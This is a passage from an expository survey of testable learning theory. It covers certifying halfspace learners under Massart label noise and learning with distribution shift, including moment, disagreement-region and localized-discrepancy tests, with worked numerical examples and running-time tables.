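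A laboratory that mislabels 10% of its samples at random produces random classification noise. If the error rate is 10% for older patients and 2% for younger ones, the noise is Massart noise with η = 10%. A doctor who always misdiagnoses the patients closest to the decision boundary produces adversarial noise, even if only 1% of all labels are wrong.

Massart noise is easier to handle than adversarial noise because the correct label is the more likely one at every point. Its probability exceeds that of the wrong label by at least β = 1 − 2η, the noise margin. A halfspace that disagrees with the true one on 5% of the points therefore has an error at least 0.05·β higher, which is 4 percentage points for η = 10%. So any halfspace with near-optimal error must be close to the true one. Unlike an adversary, Massart noise also cannot corrupt a whole band around the learner's boundary.

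Random classification noise is milder still. Under the Gaussian, the average of y·x is 0.80·β·w*, where w* is the true direction, so the noise shortens this vector without changing its direction. Massart noise can change the direction, for example by flipping labels only on one side of the space.

### Comparing one halfspace with every rival

Nobody can test a noise model directly, because that would require estimating the probability that each point's label is flipped, and a sample from a continuous distribution never contains the same point twice. Goel and colleagues instead test a consequence of the model, that no halfspace has a noticeably lower error than the one the learner found.

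Let h be the learner's halfspace, h′ any rival, and θ the angle between their directions. Both are homogeneous. Their errors differ only because of points on which they disagree, and at each of these points exactly one of them is wrong. Therefore

error(h) − error(h′) = 2·P(h is wrong and they disagree) − P(they disagree).

Under the Gaussian, h and a rival halfspace at angle θ to it disagree with probability θ/π. Let e be the error of h, and suppose h's mistakes are also spread like a Gaussian sample. Then a θ/π share of those mistakes lies where the two halfspaces disagree, and h's error minus the rival's is −(1 − 2e)·θ/π. This is never positive when e is at most 1/2, so the rival is no better than h. For example, if e = 30% and θ is 18 degrees, the halfspaces disagree on 10% of the points. That 10% consists of 3% where h is wrong and 7% where it is right, so the rival's error is 30% −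 3% + 7% = 34%.

For other data, the tester has to certify two facts about every possible rival. The region of disagreement must contain at least about θ/π of all points, and at most about θ/π of h's mistakes. If both hold up to a relative error μ and an additive error ε, the difference is at most

[2e(1 + μ) − (1 − μ)]·θ/π + 2ε.

When e is at most 1/2 − c, setting μ = c makes the bracket at most −2c², so h is within 2ε of the best halfspace. For c = 0.1, this bound is 0.8 · 1.1 − 0.9 = −0.02.

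The strip test that certified error O(opt) + ε is too crude for this because its upper limit is roughly 50 times the Gaussian value and it has no lower limit.

### Moments in every strip

Checking rivals one at a time would take time 2^Ω(d). The disagreement tester of Goel and colleagues covers them all in polynomial time for fixed μ:

1. Cut space into strips of width ε parallel to the boundary of h. For ε = 0.01 there are about 920 strips, plus the two outer regions.
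2. In each strip, average every product of powers of the coordinates up to a fixed degree k, counting points outside the strip as 0.
3. Reject if any of these averages differs from its Gaussian value by more than a small slack.

Within a thin strip, the distance to h's boundary is nearly constant, so which side of the rival's boundary a point falls on depends almost entirely on its position along one perpendicular direction v. For example, in the strip between distances 0.50 and 0.51, a rival with tan θ = 0.5 disagrees with h on every point with v·x below −1.02 and on none with v·x above −1.00. Under the Gaussian, 15.4% of the strip lies below the first cut-off and 15.9% below the second, so the share of disagreement is between the two. Each cut-off defines a halfspace, and halfspaces have low-degree sandwiching polynomials. So if the strip's moments match the Gaussian's, its share of disagreement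 is close to the Gaussian share. The tester doesn't need to know v, because the moments cover all directions.

The required degree k depends on the total error across the strips. In a strip where the rival's cut-off is t, the polynomials have an error of order 1/√k or 1/t², whichever is smaller. Since t is proportional to the strip's distance from h's boundary divided by θ, the error is of order 1/√k within a distance of order θ·k^(1/4) and falls as 1/t² beyond it. The errors sum to order θ/k^(1/4), so keeping the total below μθ requires k of order 1/μ⁴.

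For random classification noise, the tester can run this procedure twice, once on all points and once on only the points h misclassifies. If h is the true halfspace, the misclassified points are exactly those whose labels were flipped. The flips do not depend on the points, so the misclassified points are a Gaussian sample and pass the test.

### A test that still passes after points disappear

Under Massart noise, the mistakes need not follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the noise flips 30% of the labels where x₂ is negative and none where x₂ is positive. This noise satisfies the model with η = 30%, but every mistake has a negative x₂. The average of x₂ over the mistakes is −0.80 instead of 0, so a moment test would reject data that it must accept.

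Two steps can produce the same data. The first flips 30% of all labels at random, which makes the mistakes a Gaussian sample. In the second, an adversary restores some of the labels, here all those with positive x₂. Any Massart noise arises this way, so the mistakes are always what remains of a Gaussian sample after an adversary has removed points. A suitable test must therefore accept every subset of any set it accepts.

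The argument about rivals requires only an upper limit on the number of mistakes in the region of disagreement, and removing points can only lower that number. The spectral test uses this fact. In each strip, it sums p(x)² over the mistakes for each polynomial p of degree at most k, then divides by the largest number of mistakes that the noise bound allows. It rejects if, for any such p, the result exceeds the Gaussian average of p² by more than a small slack. An eigenvalue calculation checks all the polynomials at once. Since p² is never negative, removing points cannot turn acceptance into rejection. In the example, if the divisor is the number of labels flipped in the first step, the result for p = x₂ falls from 1 to 0.5 when all strips are combined.

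To be sound, the tester only needs to bound the averages of squared polynomials. Let g equal 1 on a region and 0 elsewhere. If a polynomial p is never below g, then neither is p². The average of p² therefore bounds how many mistakes the region can contain, and this bound is tight if p is close to g under the Gaussian. The idea comes from spectral outlier removal, but here the tester deletes nothing and checks each strip once.

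The complete tester-learner works as follows:

1. Run any learner that recovers the true direction accurately under Gaussian points and Massart noise.
2. Run the disagreement tester on all points.
3. Reject if the output's error is above 1/2 − c/2.
4. Set aside the mistakes extremely close to the boundary, and reject if they make up more than an O(ε) share of the data. The learner recovers the direction only approximately, so some of these may be its own mistakes and not flipped labels.
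5. Run the spectral test on the other mistakes.

If the noise bound is 1/2 − c for a constant c, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. When it accepts, its output is within ε of the best halfspace on the data set, even if the examples were not drawn independently. Independence matters only for extending the guarantee to new examples.

The exponent grows polynomially in 1/c. The disagreement tester uses degree of order 1/μ⁴ and the spectral tester 1/μ⁵. At c = 0.1, the degrees are about 10,000 and 100,000 before constants, which is too high for any computer to run either test, even with ten coordinates.

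### When every label is a coin flip

At a noise rate of exactly 1/2, the labels are fair coin flips and carry no information about the points. Every hypothesis then has error 1/2, so the learner can return any of them and succeed.

A tester-learner that must accept such data has a much harder task. By soundness, accepting means that no halfspace has error noticeably below 1/2, and the tester must establish this from the examples alone. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the data are Gaussian points with either coin-flip labels or labels that some halfspace predicts with 40% error. On the coin-flip labels, the tester-learner must usually accept, and its hypothesis has error 50%. On the other labels, it must reject or output a hypothesis with error at most 45%. Running it once and measuring the hypothesis's error on fresh examples therefore distinguishes the two cases, which is the same refutation task as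 in the argument about membership queries.

The known lower bounds for agnostic learning use sources of this kind, so the SQ bound d^Ω(1/ε²) and the cryptographic bound from striped labels apply to any tester-learner that must accept coin-flip labels.

If the noise bound is 40% instead, completeness no longer protects coin flips, and the tester can reject them. This removes the obstacle. For homogeneous halfspaces under the Gaussian, the running times are:

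| Label noise | Learning without a test | Testable learning |
|---|---|---|
| Massart, η = 1/2 − c for constant c > 0 | polynomial in d, 1/ε | polynomial in d, 1/ε |
| Massart, η = 1/2 | d^O(log(1/ε)) · 2^poly(1/ε); SQ bound d^Ω(log(1/ε)) | d^Õ(1/ε²); SQ bound d^Ω(1/ε²) |
| Adversarial | d^O(1/ε²); SQ bound d^Ω(1/ε²) | d^Õ(1/ε²); SQ bound d^Ω(1/ε²) |

In the middle row, the noise assumption helps a learner that trusts it, but provides almost no benefit if the learner has to check it. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the exponent of d is about 5 without a test and 10,000 with one.

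### Halfspaces with a threshold

In February 2026, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* extended the result to halfspaces that miss the origin. The cost depends on the halfspace's bias γ, which is the Gaussian probability of its smaller side. A homogeneous halfspace has γ = 1/2, and one that separates 2% of patients from the rest has γ = 0.02. The user supplies γ and the noise bound η, and the benchmark is the best halfspace with bias at least γ. The algorithm reaches error opt + ε in time

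d^(Õ(1/β²) · polylog(min{1/ε, 1/γ})) · poly(1/ε).

For a fixed noise margin, this is quasi-polynomial. Statistical query (SQ) algorithms need an exponent of order log(min{1/ε, 1/γ}) even without a test, so some growth with the bias seems unavoidable.

The algorithm runs an existing learner to get a halfspace h and cuts space into thin strips parallel to its boundary. It then applies three tests to each strip:

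- The mass test checks that the strip contains the right share of the points.
- The moment test checks that the low-degree moments perpendicular to h's direction are nearly Gaussian.
- The non-negativity test checks the labels. It rejects if, for some low-degree polynomial p in the perpendicular directions, the average of p(x)²·y·h(x) is less than β − ε times the average of p(x)².

The product y·h(x) is +1 where h is right and −1 where it is wrong. If h is the true halfspace and the noise is Massart, the average of this product at every point is at least β, so any weighted average with non-negative weights is also at least β. This test measures the noise margin, while the spectral test only limits where the mistakes can lie. As before, checking all polynomials reduces to an eigenvalue calculation.

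The proof that h outperforms another classifier uses a weighting concentrated on the region where the two disagree. Within a thin strip, this region is nearly a halfspace, so the proof uses that halfspace's upper sandwiching polynomial as the weighting. A non-negative polynomial in one variable is a sum of squares, so the non-negativity test applies to this weighting. Replacing the polynomial with the region's indicator function introduces an error of at most the average gap between the upper and lower polynomials.

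This gap is a problem when γ is small. A homogeneous rival always disagrees with h on a large share of the points in some strips. If thresholds are allowed, a rival perpendicular to h may disagree with it on only 1% of the points in half of the strips and on 99% in the others. Suppose β = 0.4. In a strip with 1% disagreement, the test guarantees h a lead of 0.4% of the strip's points, and a gap of 1% would exceed that lead. Earlier sandwiching polynomials of degree k have an additive gap of order 1/√k, so a gap below γ requires degree of order 1/γ².

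The paper constructs polynomials with a multiplicative gap, which is at most α times the probability of the region. With α = 0.1, the gap in the example is 0.1%, and h still leads by 0.3%. For a halfspace with threshold t, the degree is of order (|t| + 1)⁶·log²(1/α)/α². Since t is about √(2 log(1/γ)), the degree grows slowly as γ shrinks. For γ = 0.01% and α = 0.1, it is about 6 million before constants, compared with 10¹⁰ for an additive gap of the same size.

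The construction starts from the Chebyshev polynomial T_m of odd degree m, which stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1]. The ratio T_m(x)/(mx) has absolute value 1 at x = 0 and at most 1/2 once |x| exceeds 2/m. Raising it to a high even power j leaves a narrow bump at 0 and values below 2^(−j) on the rest of the interval. Adding shifted copies of the bump gives a polynomial close to 1 over a long stretch beyond the threshold and close to 0 before it. Small corrections keep it below the halfspace everywhere, and reflecting it gives the upper polynomial. The paper suggests that degree of order t² may be enough, which would reduce the exponent to order log(1/γ) for a fixed β.

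### What a small noise margin costs

The factor 1/β² in the exponent comes from testing. For a learner that assumes the noise model holds, the corresponding factor is only logarithmic in 1/β. The same paper proves an SQ lower bound of d^Ω̃(1/β²) for testable learning, even when γ is constant.

The proof adds a weak signal to the coin-flip problem. With β = 0.02, η is 49%. In the first source, each label matches the sign of x₁ with probability 51%. This is random classification noise around a halfspace, so the tester must accept, and no hypothesis has error below 49%. The second source is the same for positive x₁. For negative x₁, it labels 2% of the points −1 and the rest with a pattern that looks like coin flips but that some halfspace predicts well. By construction, this halfspace has an overall error below 42%. A tester-learner must either reject the second source or find a rule with error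 far below 49%, so it again distinguishes the hidden pattern from coin flips.

Testing Massart noise under non-Gaussian marginals is still an open problem. The authors expect it to be possible for homogeneous halfspaces, which already have fast learners under many distributions. For general halfspaces, even the known learners require Gaussian marginals.

### Running the cheap test first

Goel and colleagues propose using noise tests to choose between algorithms. A user first runs the tester-learner for Massart noise. If it accepts, its halfspace has error at most opt + ε, so the user doesn't need to run polynomial regression. If it rejects, the user runs the moment test and polynomial regression, which need no assumption about the labels. Giving each stage half of the total failure probability preserves the overall guarantee.

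This works because soundness holds even when the noise assumption is false. If the tester assumed Massart noise, the user could not tell whether to stop after the first stage. The possible saving is large when the noise margin β is much bigger than ε. For η = 30% and ε = 0.01, 1/β² is about 6 and 1/ε² is 10,000, although the hidden constants make both algorithms impractical.

A first-stage rejection does not show whether the points or the labels violated the assumptions. If the points did, the second stage may also reject, leaving the user without a certificate.

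The 2026 tester also helps when the user trusts the assumptions but does not know the bias γ. The existing learner for general halfspaces needs γ as an input, and without it the running time rises to d^polylog(1/ε). With the tester, the user can try γ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, stopping once two successive accepted halfspaces have nearly the same error. The running time then depends on the true bias, so a halfspace that splits the data fairly evenly remains fast to learn even when ε is tiny.

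## Certifying a classifier when the test distribution differs

None of the guarantees so far cover a classifier trained on one hospital's labelled records and used at a second hospital. Suppose the second hospital has many patients' measurements but no diagnoses yet, so it cannot count the classifier's mistakes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines a model for this situation, called TDS learning.

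### Two distributions and one set of labels

A TDS learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled points from a test distribution. The training marginal is a known distribution such as the standard Gaussian, while the test marginal can be anything. The learner either rejects or outputs a hypothesis, and it must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

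- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its hypothesis has low error on the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the test marginal equals the training marginal, the learner accepts.

In the realizable case, one function in the class labels both distributions correctly, and "low" means at most ε. In general, the training labels may reveal little about the test labels, since the second hospital could even use the opposite labels without changing its unlabelled data. The benchmark therefore includes λ, the smallest sum of training and test error that a single function in the class achieves. Suppose one halfspace errs on 1% of the training distribution and 20% of the test distribution, another errs on 2% and 3%, and no other halfspace has a smaller sum. Then λ is 5%, although opt on the training distribution is at most 1%.

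The first TDS learners guaranteed an error of O(λ) + ε, and later ones guaranteed λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error any function in the class achieves on the training distribution. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Nobody can measure λ without test labels, so a user who relies on the bound must assume that some function in the class works well at both hospitals.

The definition also relies on an unchecked assumption about the training marginal. Klivans and colleagues point out that for homogeneous halfspaces, a universal tester-learner could check the training data first, so neither marginal would need to be trusted.

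### Why clean labels no longer make the problem easy

Held-out examples settle the realizable case in ordinary testable learning, but under distribution shift they measure the error on the wrong distribution.

Suppose the true rule is a halfspace with threshold 4, which labels 0.003% of Gaussian points +1. With probability about 73%, all 10,000 training examples are labeled −1. The rule "always −1" then makes no mistakes on the training sample and almost none on any held-out set of similar size. If half of the second hospital's patients lie beyond the threshold, the rule misclassifies that half.

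Even raising a TDS learner's probability of success takes more work, because it has no labelled test examples for comparing the hypotheses from several runs.

### Matching the moments of the test data

The first method adapts the moment test and works for many classes, with or without label noise. For a chosen degree k, it has three steps:

1. Average every product of powers of degree at most 2k over the test points, and reject if any average differs from its value under the training distribution by more than a small slack.
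2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p of degree at most k, with bounded coefficients, to the training labels by least squares.
3. Output sign(p).

The proof has to show that a polynomial fitted at one hospital also fits the unseen labels at the other. It uses a transfer lemma: for polynomials p₁ and p₂ of degree at most k, if the moments of the test points up to degree 2k nearly match those of the training distribution, then (p₁ − p₂)² has nearly the same average under both. This holds because (p₁ − p₂)² is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average is a weighted sum of moments that the tester has checked. If all coefficients of p₁ and p₂ are at most B in absolute value and each of these test moments is within Δ of the corresponding training moment, the two averages differ by at most B²·d^(4k)·Δ.

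Absolute differences do not transfer in this way. Let p₁ = x and p₂ = 1, and compare the Gaussian with data that are +1 or −1 equally often. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so (x − 1)² averages 2 under both, but |x − 1| averages 1.17 under the Gaussian and 1.00 on the other data.

Now let f be the true function in the realizable case, with sandwiching polynomials p_l and p_u. The proof that p works on the test data runs as follows:

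1. Under the training distribution, p and p_l are both close to f, so they are close to each other.
2. By the transfer lemma, p and p_l are also close on the test points.
3. The lemma also shows that p_u and p_l are close on the test points. Since f lies between them everywhere, p_l is close to f there.
4. So p is close to f on the test points. Wherever sign(p) differs from f, (p − f)² is at least 1, so the share of mistakes is at most the average of (p − f)².

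"Close" has to mean a small average squared difference because of step 2. The learner obtained p from the training data, and p may cross p_l many times, so |p − p_l| is not a polynomial and its average could change from training to test. Ordinary testable learning avoids this difficulty because the learner fits p to the same data used to evaluate it in the proof.

The method therefore requires sandwiching polynomials whose squared gap, (p_u − p_l)², has a small average under the training distribution. This is stronger than requiring a small average gap. If the gap is 100 on one point in 10,000 and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.01, but its square averages 1.

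The duality theorem that produced sandwiching polynomials for many classes does not bound the squared gap, so Klivans and colleagues adapted explicit constructions from research on pseudorandomness. For decision trees, cutting off the tree at a fixed depth still works. The gap is always 0 or 2, so squaring it only doubles its average. For a tree with 100 leaves, the depth needed to bring the average below 0.1 rises from 11 to 12.

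With noisy labels, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε. Let f now be the function that achieves λ. Each training label that disagrees with f contributes 4 to the squared difference between the labels and f, so if f has training error λ_train, its root-mean-square distance from the labels is 2√λ_train. The proof uses this distance twice, first to compare p with the labels and then to compare the labels with f. Squaring the total of 4√λ_train gives 16·λ_train, and separating this from the terms in ε doubles the factor to 32. The guarantee is 32% + ε at λ = 1% and 64% + ε at λ = 2%, which is worse than random guessing.

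### Counting the test points whose labels are uncertain

The moment test rejects any test set that looks different from the training data, even if the difference is harmless. In the realizable case, the learner can instead count the test points whose labels the training data leave uncertain.

Suppose the true classifier is a homogeneous halfspace in the plane, and the training data determine the direction of its boundary line to within 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. Rotating the learner's line by this much in both directions sweeps out a double wedge with an angle of 0.04 radians. Outside the wedge, every halfspace that might be the true one gives the same label as the learner's, so the learner's label is correct. The Gaussian is symmetric under rotation, so the wedge contains 0.04/π of its probability, or about 1.3%.

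Out of 10,000 Gaussian test points, about 127 fall in the wedge, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the user tolerates 2% error, the learner can reject whenever the count exceeds 200, which almost never happens for Gaussian points. When the count is at most 200, the classifier mislabels at most 200 test points, whatever distribution they came from. If 900 points fall in the wedge, the learner rejects, even though its classifier may label all of them correctly.

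Suppose instead that all the test points lie in one tight cluster far from the boundary. A moment test rejects them, but the wedge test accepts them because none are uncertain.

The set of uncertain points is called the disagreement region, a term from active learning, where a learner requests labels only for uncertain points. For a general class, the region contains every point on which two functions in the class disagree even though both are within some small ε′ of the learner's hypothesis on the training distribution. The method works if this region has a small probability under the training distribution. Otherwise the tester would reject even test data that had not shifted.

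In higher dimensions, the same uncertainty about the boundary's direction affects more points. If the boundary's normal vector w is known to within a distance β, a point x is uncertain roughly when |w·x| is below β·|x|. Since |x| is typically about √d, an uncertainty of 0.02 makes about 16% of Gaussian points uncertain when d = 100. To bring this back to 1.3%, w must be known to within about 0.0016. Klivans and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, (d/ε)^(3/2) labelled training examples and d/ε + 1/ε² unlabelled test points are enough. For d = 100 and ε = 2%, the formulas give about 350,000 labelled examples and 7,500 unlabelled points.

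When the labels are noisy, the learner can no longer exclude any halfspace with certainty. For homogeneous halfspaces under an isotropic log-concave training distribution, an existing noise-tolerant learner can still find a direction within an angle of O(λ) + ε of the best one. The algorithm then runs the earlier strip test on the test points to certify that the best halfspace and the learner's halfspace disagree on few of them. It runs in polynomial time and achieves error O(λ) + ε. The test accepts every isotropic log-concave test marginal, even if it differs from the training marginal.

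### Halfspaces with a distant threshold

A test based only on the disagreement region fails for halfspaces with a threshold. Let d = 100 and suppose the true halfspace has threshold 10. It labels about one Gaussian point in 10²³ as +1, so every training label will be −1. Halfspaces with threshold 10 in any direction fit these labels equally well. Any point at distance 10 or more from the origin lies inside at least one of these halfspaces and outside others, so it is in the disagreement region. About 48% of Gaussian points are that far out. The tester would have to reject Gaussian test data, even though the rule "always −1" is almost perfect on them. Shrinking the region would require a number of training examples exponential in d.

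Moments help in this case. Suppose the true halfspace has threshold 4 in an unknown direction w, and the sixth moments of the test points match the Gaussian's. Then the average of (w·x)⁶ is 15, and by Markov's inequality at most 15/4⁶, or 0.4%, of the test points have w·x ≥ 4. Always predicting −1 therefore has an error of at most 0.4% on the test points, and the learner does not need to find w. A sandwiching argument would need a far higher degree, because it must also cover halfspaces whose boundary passes through the bulk of the data.

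The combined algorithm by Klivans and colleagues first looks at how often the rarer label occurs in the training data:

- If its share is below a cut-off that is polynomial in ε, the threshold must be large. The algorithm checks the moments of the test points up to degree O(log(1/ε)), and if they match, it outputs the more common label for every point.
- Otherwise, the training data contain enough examples of both labels to determine the halfspace accurately. The algorithm averages the vectors y·x to find the direction, chooses the threshold with the fewest training mistakes, and counts the test points in the disagreement region.

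The first case determines the running time, which is d^O(log(1/ε)). At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the exponent is about 5, compared with about 10,000 for moment matching alone.

### What the shift costs even without label noise

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) proved in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* that the exponent log(1/ε) is close to the best possible for statistical query (SQ) algorithms. Suppose every training label is −1. The constant rule and a halfspace with a distant threshold both fit these data. Now suppose the test data are Gaussian except along one hidden direction, in which slightly more than a 2ε share of the points lies beyond the threshold. The two rules disagree on all of those points, so no hypothesis has error at most ε under both, and a TDS learner must reject. But it must accept Gaussian test data, so it has to detect the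 hidden points.

Distributions whose low-degree moments are identical to the Gaussian's are hard for statistical query (SQ) algorithms to detect, which gives a lower bound of d^Ω̃(log(1/ε)). The bound applies only when d is at most of order ε^(−1/4), so for d = 10, ε must be around 10⁻⁴ or smaller.

The SQ bound does not apply to a single halfspace if each label makes up at least an ε fraction of the training distribution, a condition called ε-balance. The learner can then determine the halfspace in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The bound still applies to an intersection of two halfspaces with thresholds, even under ε-balance, because one of the halfspaces can cut off a distant region that contains no training data.

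For monotone functions and convex sets, the number of samples needed is exponential in d. Earlier lower bounds for these classes relied on random labels, but Klivans and colleagues prove similar bounds under distribution shift with noiseless labels. For monotone functions on the d-bit cube, the proof draws a long list of M random strings and considers two possible labelling functions. One gives −1 to every string. The other gives +1 to strings that are at or above some listed string in every position, and −1 to the rest. A fresh random string almost never meets this condition, so the training labels are all −1 under both functions. If the test points come from the list, the second function gives them all +1. The learner cannot tell which function is correct, so it must reject. But a small sample from the list looks exactly like a uniform sample, which the learner must accept.

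The theorem requires 2^(0.04d) training examples or 2^(0.04d) test points, which is about 10¹² for d = 1,000. The same bound holds for convex sets under the Gaussian, with the convex hull of a list of Gaussian points replacing the strings above the list. In both cases, agnostic learning without a shift takes only 2^Õ(√d) time at fixed ε.

For these two classes, a shift with clean labels is thus harder to handle than label noise without a shift. The shift is easier for halfspaces under the Gaussian, since agnostic learning takes SQ algorithms time d^Ω(1/ε²). It is also easier for parities. Klivans and colleagues describe agnostic learning of parities as believed to take nearly exponential time, whereas TDS learning with clean labels takes polynomial time under any training distribution. If a test string is the bitwise sum, modulo 2, of some training strings, their labels determine its label.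 The disagreement region consists of all other strings. After m training examples, a fresh string from the same distribution lies in this region with probability at most d/m, which is 1% for d = 100 and m = 10,000.

### Testing only the chosen classifier

Researchers in domain adaptation, which studies how to transfer a model to a new population, have long bounded the test error using a distance between the training and test distributions. Their usual choice is the discrepancy distance. For each pair of functions in the class, it compares how often the two functions disagree on the training distribution and on the test distribution, then takes the largest difference. No efficient algorithm is known for computing it, even for halfspaces.

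A user who already has a classifier h does not need to compare all pairs. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, defined the localized discrepancy of h as the largest value of

P_test(h ≠ f) − P_train(h ≠ f)

over the functions f in some neighbourhood of h. The neighbourhood must contain the function f* that achieves λ, and it can be as large as the whole class. If the localized discrepancy is at most ε, then

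test error of h ≤ test error of f* + P_test(h ≠ f*)
≤ test error of f* + P_train(h ≠ f*) + ε
≤ test error of f* + training error of f* + training error of h + ε.

The first two terms of the last line add up to λ. If h comes from an agnostic learner, its training error is at most opt + ε, so the test error is at most λ + opt + 2ε. With opt = 1% and λ = 3%, this bound is 4% + 2ε, while the earlier bound of 32λ + ε is 96% + ε.

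When the neighbourhood is the whole class, the tester compares averages of h(x) times each low-degree product of powers, known as the Chow parameters of h, together with the ordinary moments. For functions with values +1 and −1,

P(h ≠ f) = ½ − ½·(average of h·f).

Replacing f by its upper sandwiching polynomial p_u changes the average of h·f by at most the average of p_u − p_l, because h is always +1 or −1. The average of h·p_u is a weighted sum of Chow parameters, and the average of p_u − p_l is a weighted sum of moments. If the Chow parameters and moments of the test distribution match those of the training distribution, h cannot disagree with any function in the class much more often on the test data than on the training data.

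This argument doesn't require comparing two polynomials, so ordinary sandwiching is enough. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used it to obtain the first TDS learner for degree-2 polynomial threshold functions (PTFs). For constant-depth circuits with s gates, the exponent of d grows only like a power of log s. The earlier exponent, from squared sandwiching, was √s times such a power and applied only to formulas, which are circuits that use each intermediate result once. The same test can use lower-degree sandwiching polynomials from later work, such as those found in 2026 for intersections of halfspaces.

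### Separating the test from the training

The tester takes h as given, so a company with large computers can train the classifier and each hospital can run its own test. Speed then matters most for the test.

The earlier algorithm of Klivans and colleagues learns intersections of K halfspaces when the training distribution is Gaussian and the labels are clean and ε-balanced. It first finds a low-dimensional subspace that nearly contains the normal vectors of all K hyperplanes. It then lists a fine grid of candidate intersections in that subspace, keeps those with low training error, and measures how often they disagree with each other on the test points. If one of these candidates is nearly correct on the test points and all of them nearly agree there, then all of them are nearly correct, and the learner can output any one.

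Chandrasekaran and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparisons with a simpler tester, which counts the test points close to any of h's K hyperplanes and those very far from the origin. If h is accurate enough on the Gaussian, it can differ from the true intersection f only at such points. Suppose instead that x is neither close to a hyperplane nor far out, but f(x) = +1 and h(x) = −1. Because f is balanced, its +1 region contains a ball of reasonable size. The region is convex, so it also contains the cone joining x to this ball. Near the tip of the cone, h is still −1, so h and f would disagree on a noticeable share of Gaussian points, contradicting h's accuracy. If f(x) = −1 and h(x) = +1, a hyperplane through x separates it from the +1 region of f, so f is −1 on at least half of every small ball around x, while h is still +1 there.

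This test takes time polynomial in d, K and 1/ε. It accepts every test marginal that has bounded fourth moments and a bounded density along every direction, including distributions with heavy tails or several peaks. Training takes much longer, poly(d)·2^O(K⁵/ε), because h must be extremely accurate. For K = 2 and ε = 0.1, ignoring the constant in the exponent, the second factor is 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶. The method also tolerates very little label noise, with λ no larger than about e^(−K/ε), ignoring logarithmic factors.

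In another version, a slower test allows much faster training. Training takes time poly(d)·(K/ε)^O(K³), and testing takes time (dK)^O(log(1/ε)). With the same K and ε, the factor (K/ε)^(K³) is 20⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. This version accepts fewer test distributions.

The same approach works for convex sets that vary in only K directions. The training phase finds those directions, and the tester divides the subspace they span into small cells. It rejects if any cell contains too many test points, since those points could all lie where h is wrong.

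The main running times for TDS learning of classifiers are:

| Class | Training distribution | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous halfspaces | Isotropic log-concave | O(λ) + ε | polynomial in d, 1/ε |
| General halfspaces, clean labels | Gaussian | ε | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| General halfspaces | Gaussian, uniform on the cube | λ + opt + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of K halfspaces | Gaussian, uniform on the cube | λ + opt + ε | d^Õ(K⁶/ε²) |
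| Balanced intersections of K halfspaces, clean labels | Gaussian | ε | poly(d) · 2^O(K⁵/ε) |
| Balanced convex sets varying in K directions, clean labels | Gaussian | ε | poly(d) · 2^poly(K/ε) |
| Decision trees with s leaves | Uniform on the cube | λ + opt + ε | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Circuits of depth t with s gates | Uniform on the cube | λ + opt + ε | d^(O(log(s/ε))^O(t)) |
| PTFs of degree 2 | Gaussian, uniform on the cube | λ + opt + ε | d^Õ(1/ε⁹) |
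| Parities, clean labels | Any on the cube | ε | polynomial in d, 1/ε |
| Monotone functions, clean labels | Uniform on the cube | ε | at least 2^Ω(d) |
| All convex sets, clean labels | Gaussian | ε | at least 2^Ω(d) |

For general halfspaces with noisy labels, the upper bound in the table is far above the known lower bound. According to *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026), the only known lower bound for error λ + opt + ε is d^Ω̃(log(1/ε)), which holds even for clean labels. Stavropoulos proves an SQ lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for a stricter error criterion.

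### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to functions with real-valued outputs, such as a network that predicts a patient's blood pressure. The definition stays the same, but error is now the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and label. The guarantee is again λ + opt + ε, with λ and opt defined using this error.

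Real-valued networks can be easier to approximate with polynomials than classifiers are. A classifier jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, so no polynomial can approximate it closely at every nearby point. The networks in the paper have activation functions of limited slope, so some polynomial is close to the network at every point of a ball around the origin. This holds for any test distribution, so no sandwiching is needed inside the ball. If the training distribution has unbounded support, a moment test certifies that test points outside the ball contribute little. The method requires tails lighter than exponential but, unlike earlier TDS learners, does not need the training points to be spread out.

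For training data in a ball of radius 1, the algorithm uses a kernel, a formula that computes the inner product of two points' feature lists, such as all their low-degree monomials, without writing the lists out. The learner fits a function by kernel regression. The tester then takes a set of reference points from both distributions and describes every other point by features computed from its kernel values with them. It averages the product of each pair of features over fresh training points and over fresh test points, then compares the two resulting matrices. If they are close enough, no weighted sum of the features has a much larger average square on the test data than on the training data. The learner's function and a good approximation to the best network are both such sums, so their difference is too, and its average square is not much larger on the test data, as in the moment method.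 With 1,000 reference points, each matrix has 1,000 rows, whereas there are 4.6 million monomials of degree at most 4 in 100 dimensions.

The running times for bounded training data, where M is a bound on the size of the labels, are:

| Network | Running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, sigmoid activations | polynomial in d, M, 1/ε |
| A single ReLU, max(0, w·x) | poly(d, M) · 2^O(1/ε) |
| Depth t, sigmoid activations | poly(d, M) · 2^O((log(1/ε))^(t−1)) |
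| Depth t, any activations with slope at most 1, k neurons in the first hidden layer | poly(d, M) · 2^Õ(k^1.5·2^(t−1)/ε) |

These bounds treat the network's other parameters, such as the size of its weights, as constants. They match the best known running times for learning the same networks without distribution shift. The training distribution must also be hypercontractive, so that test data drawn from it pass the matrix comparison.

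The test labels also need some limit, even though the learner never sees them. If one test patient in a billion had a blood pressure reading of 10¹², that patient alone would add 10¹⁵ to the average squared error, and a sample of ordinary size would almost certainly miss that patient. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that an assumption of this kind is necessary, and that a bound on any moment of the labels above the second is enough.

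## What error can be promised without test labels

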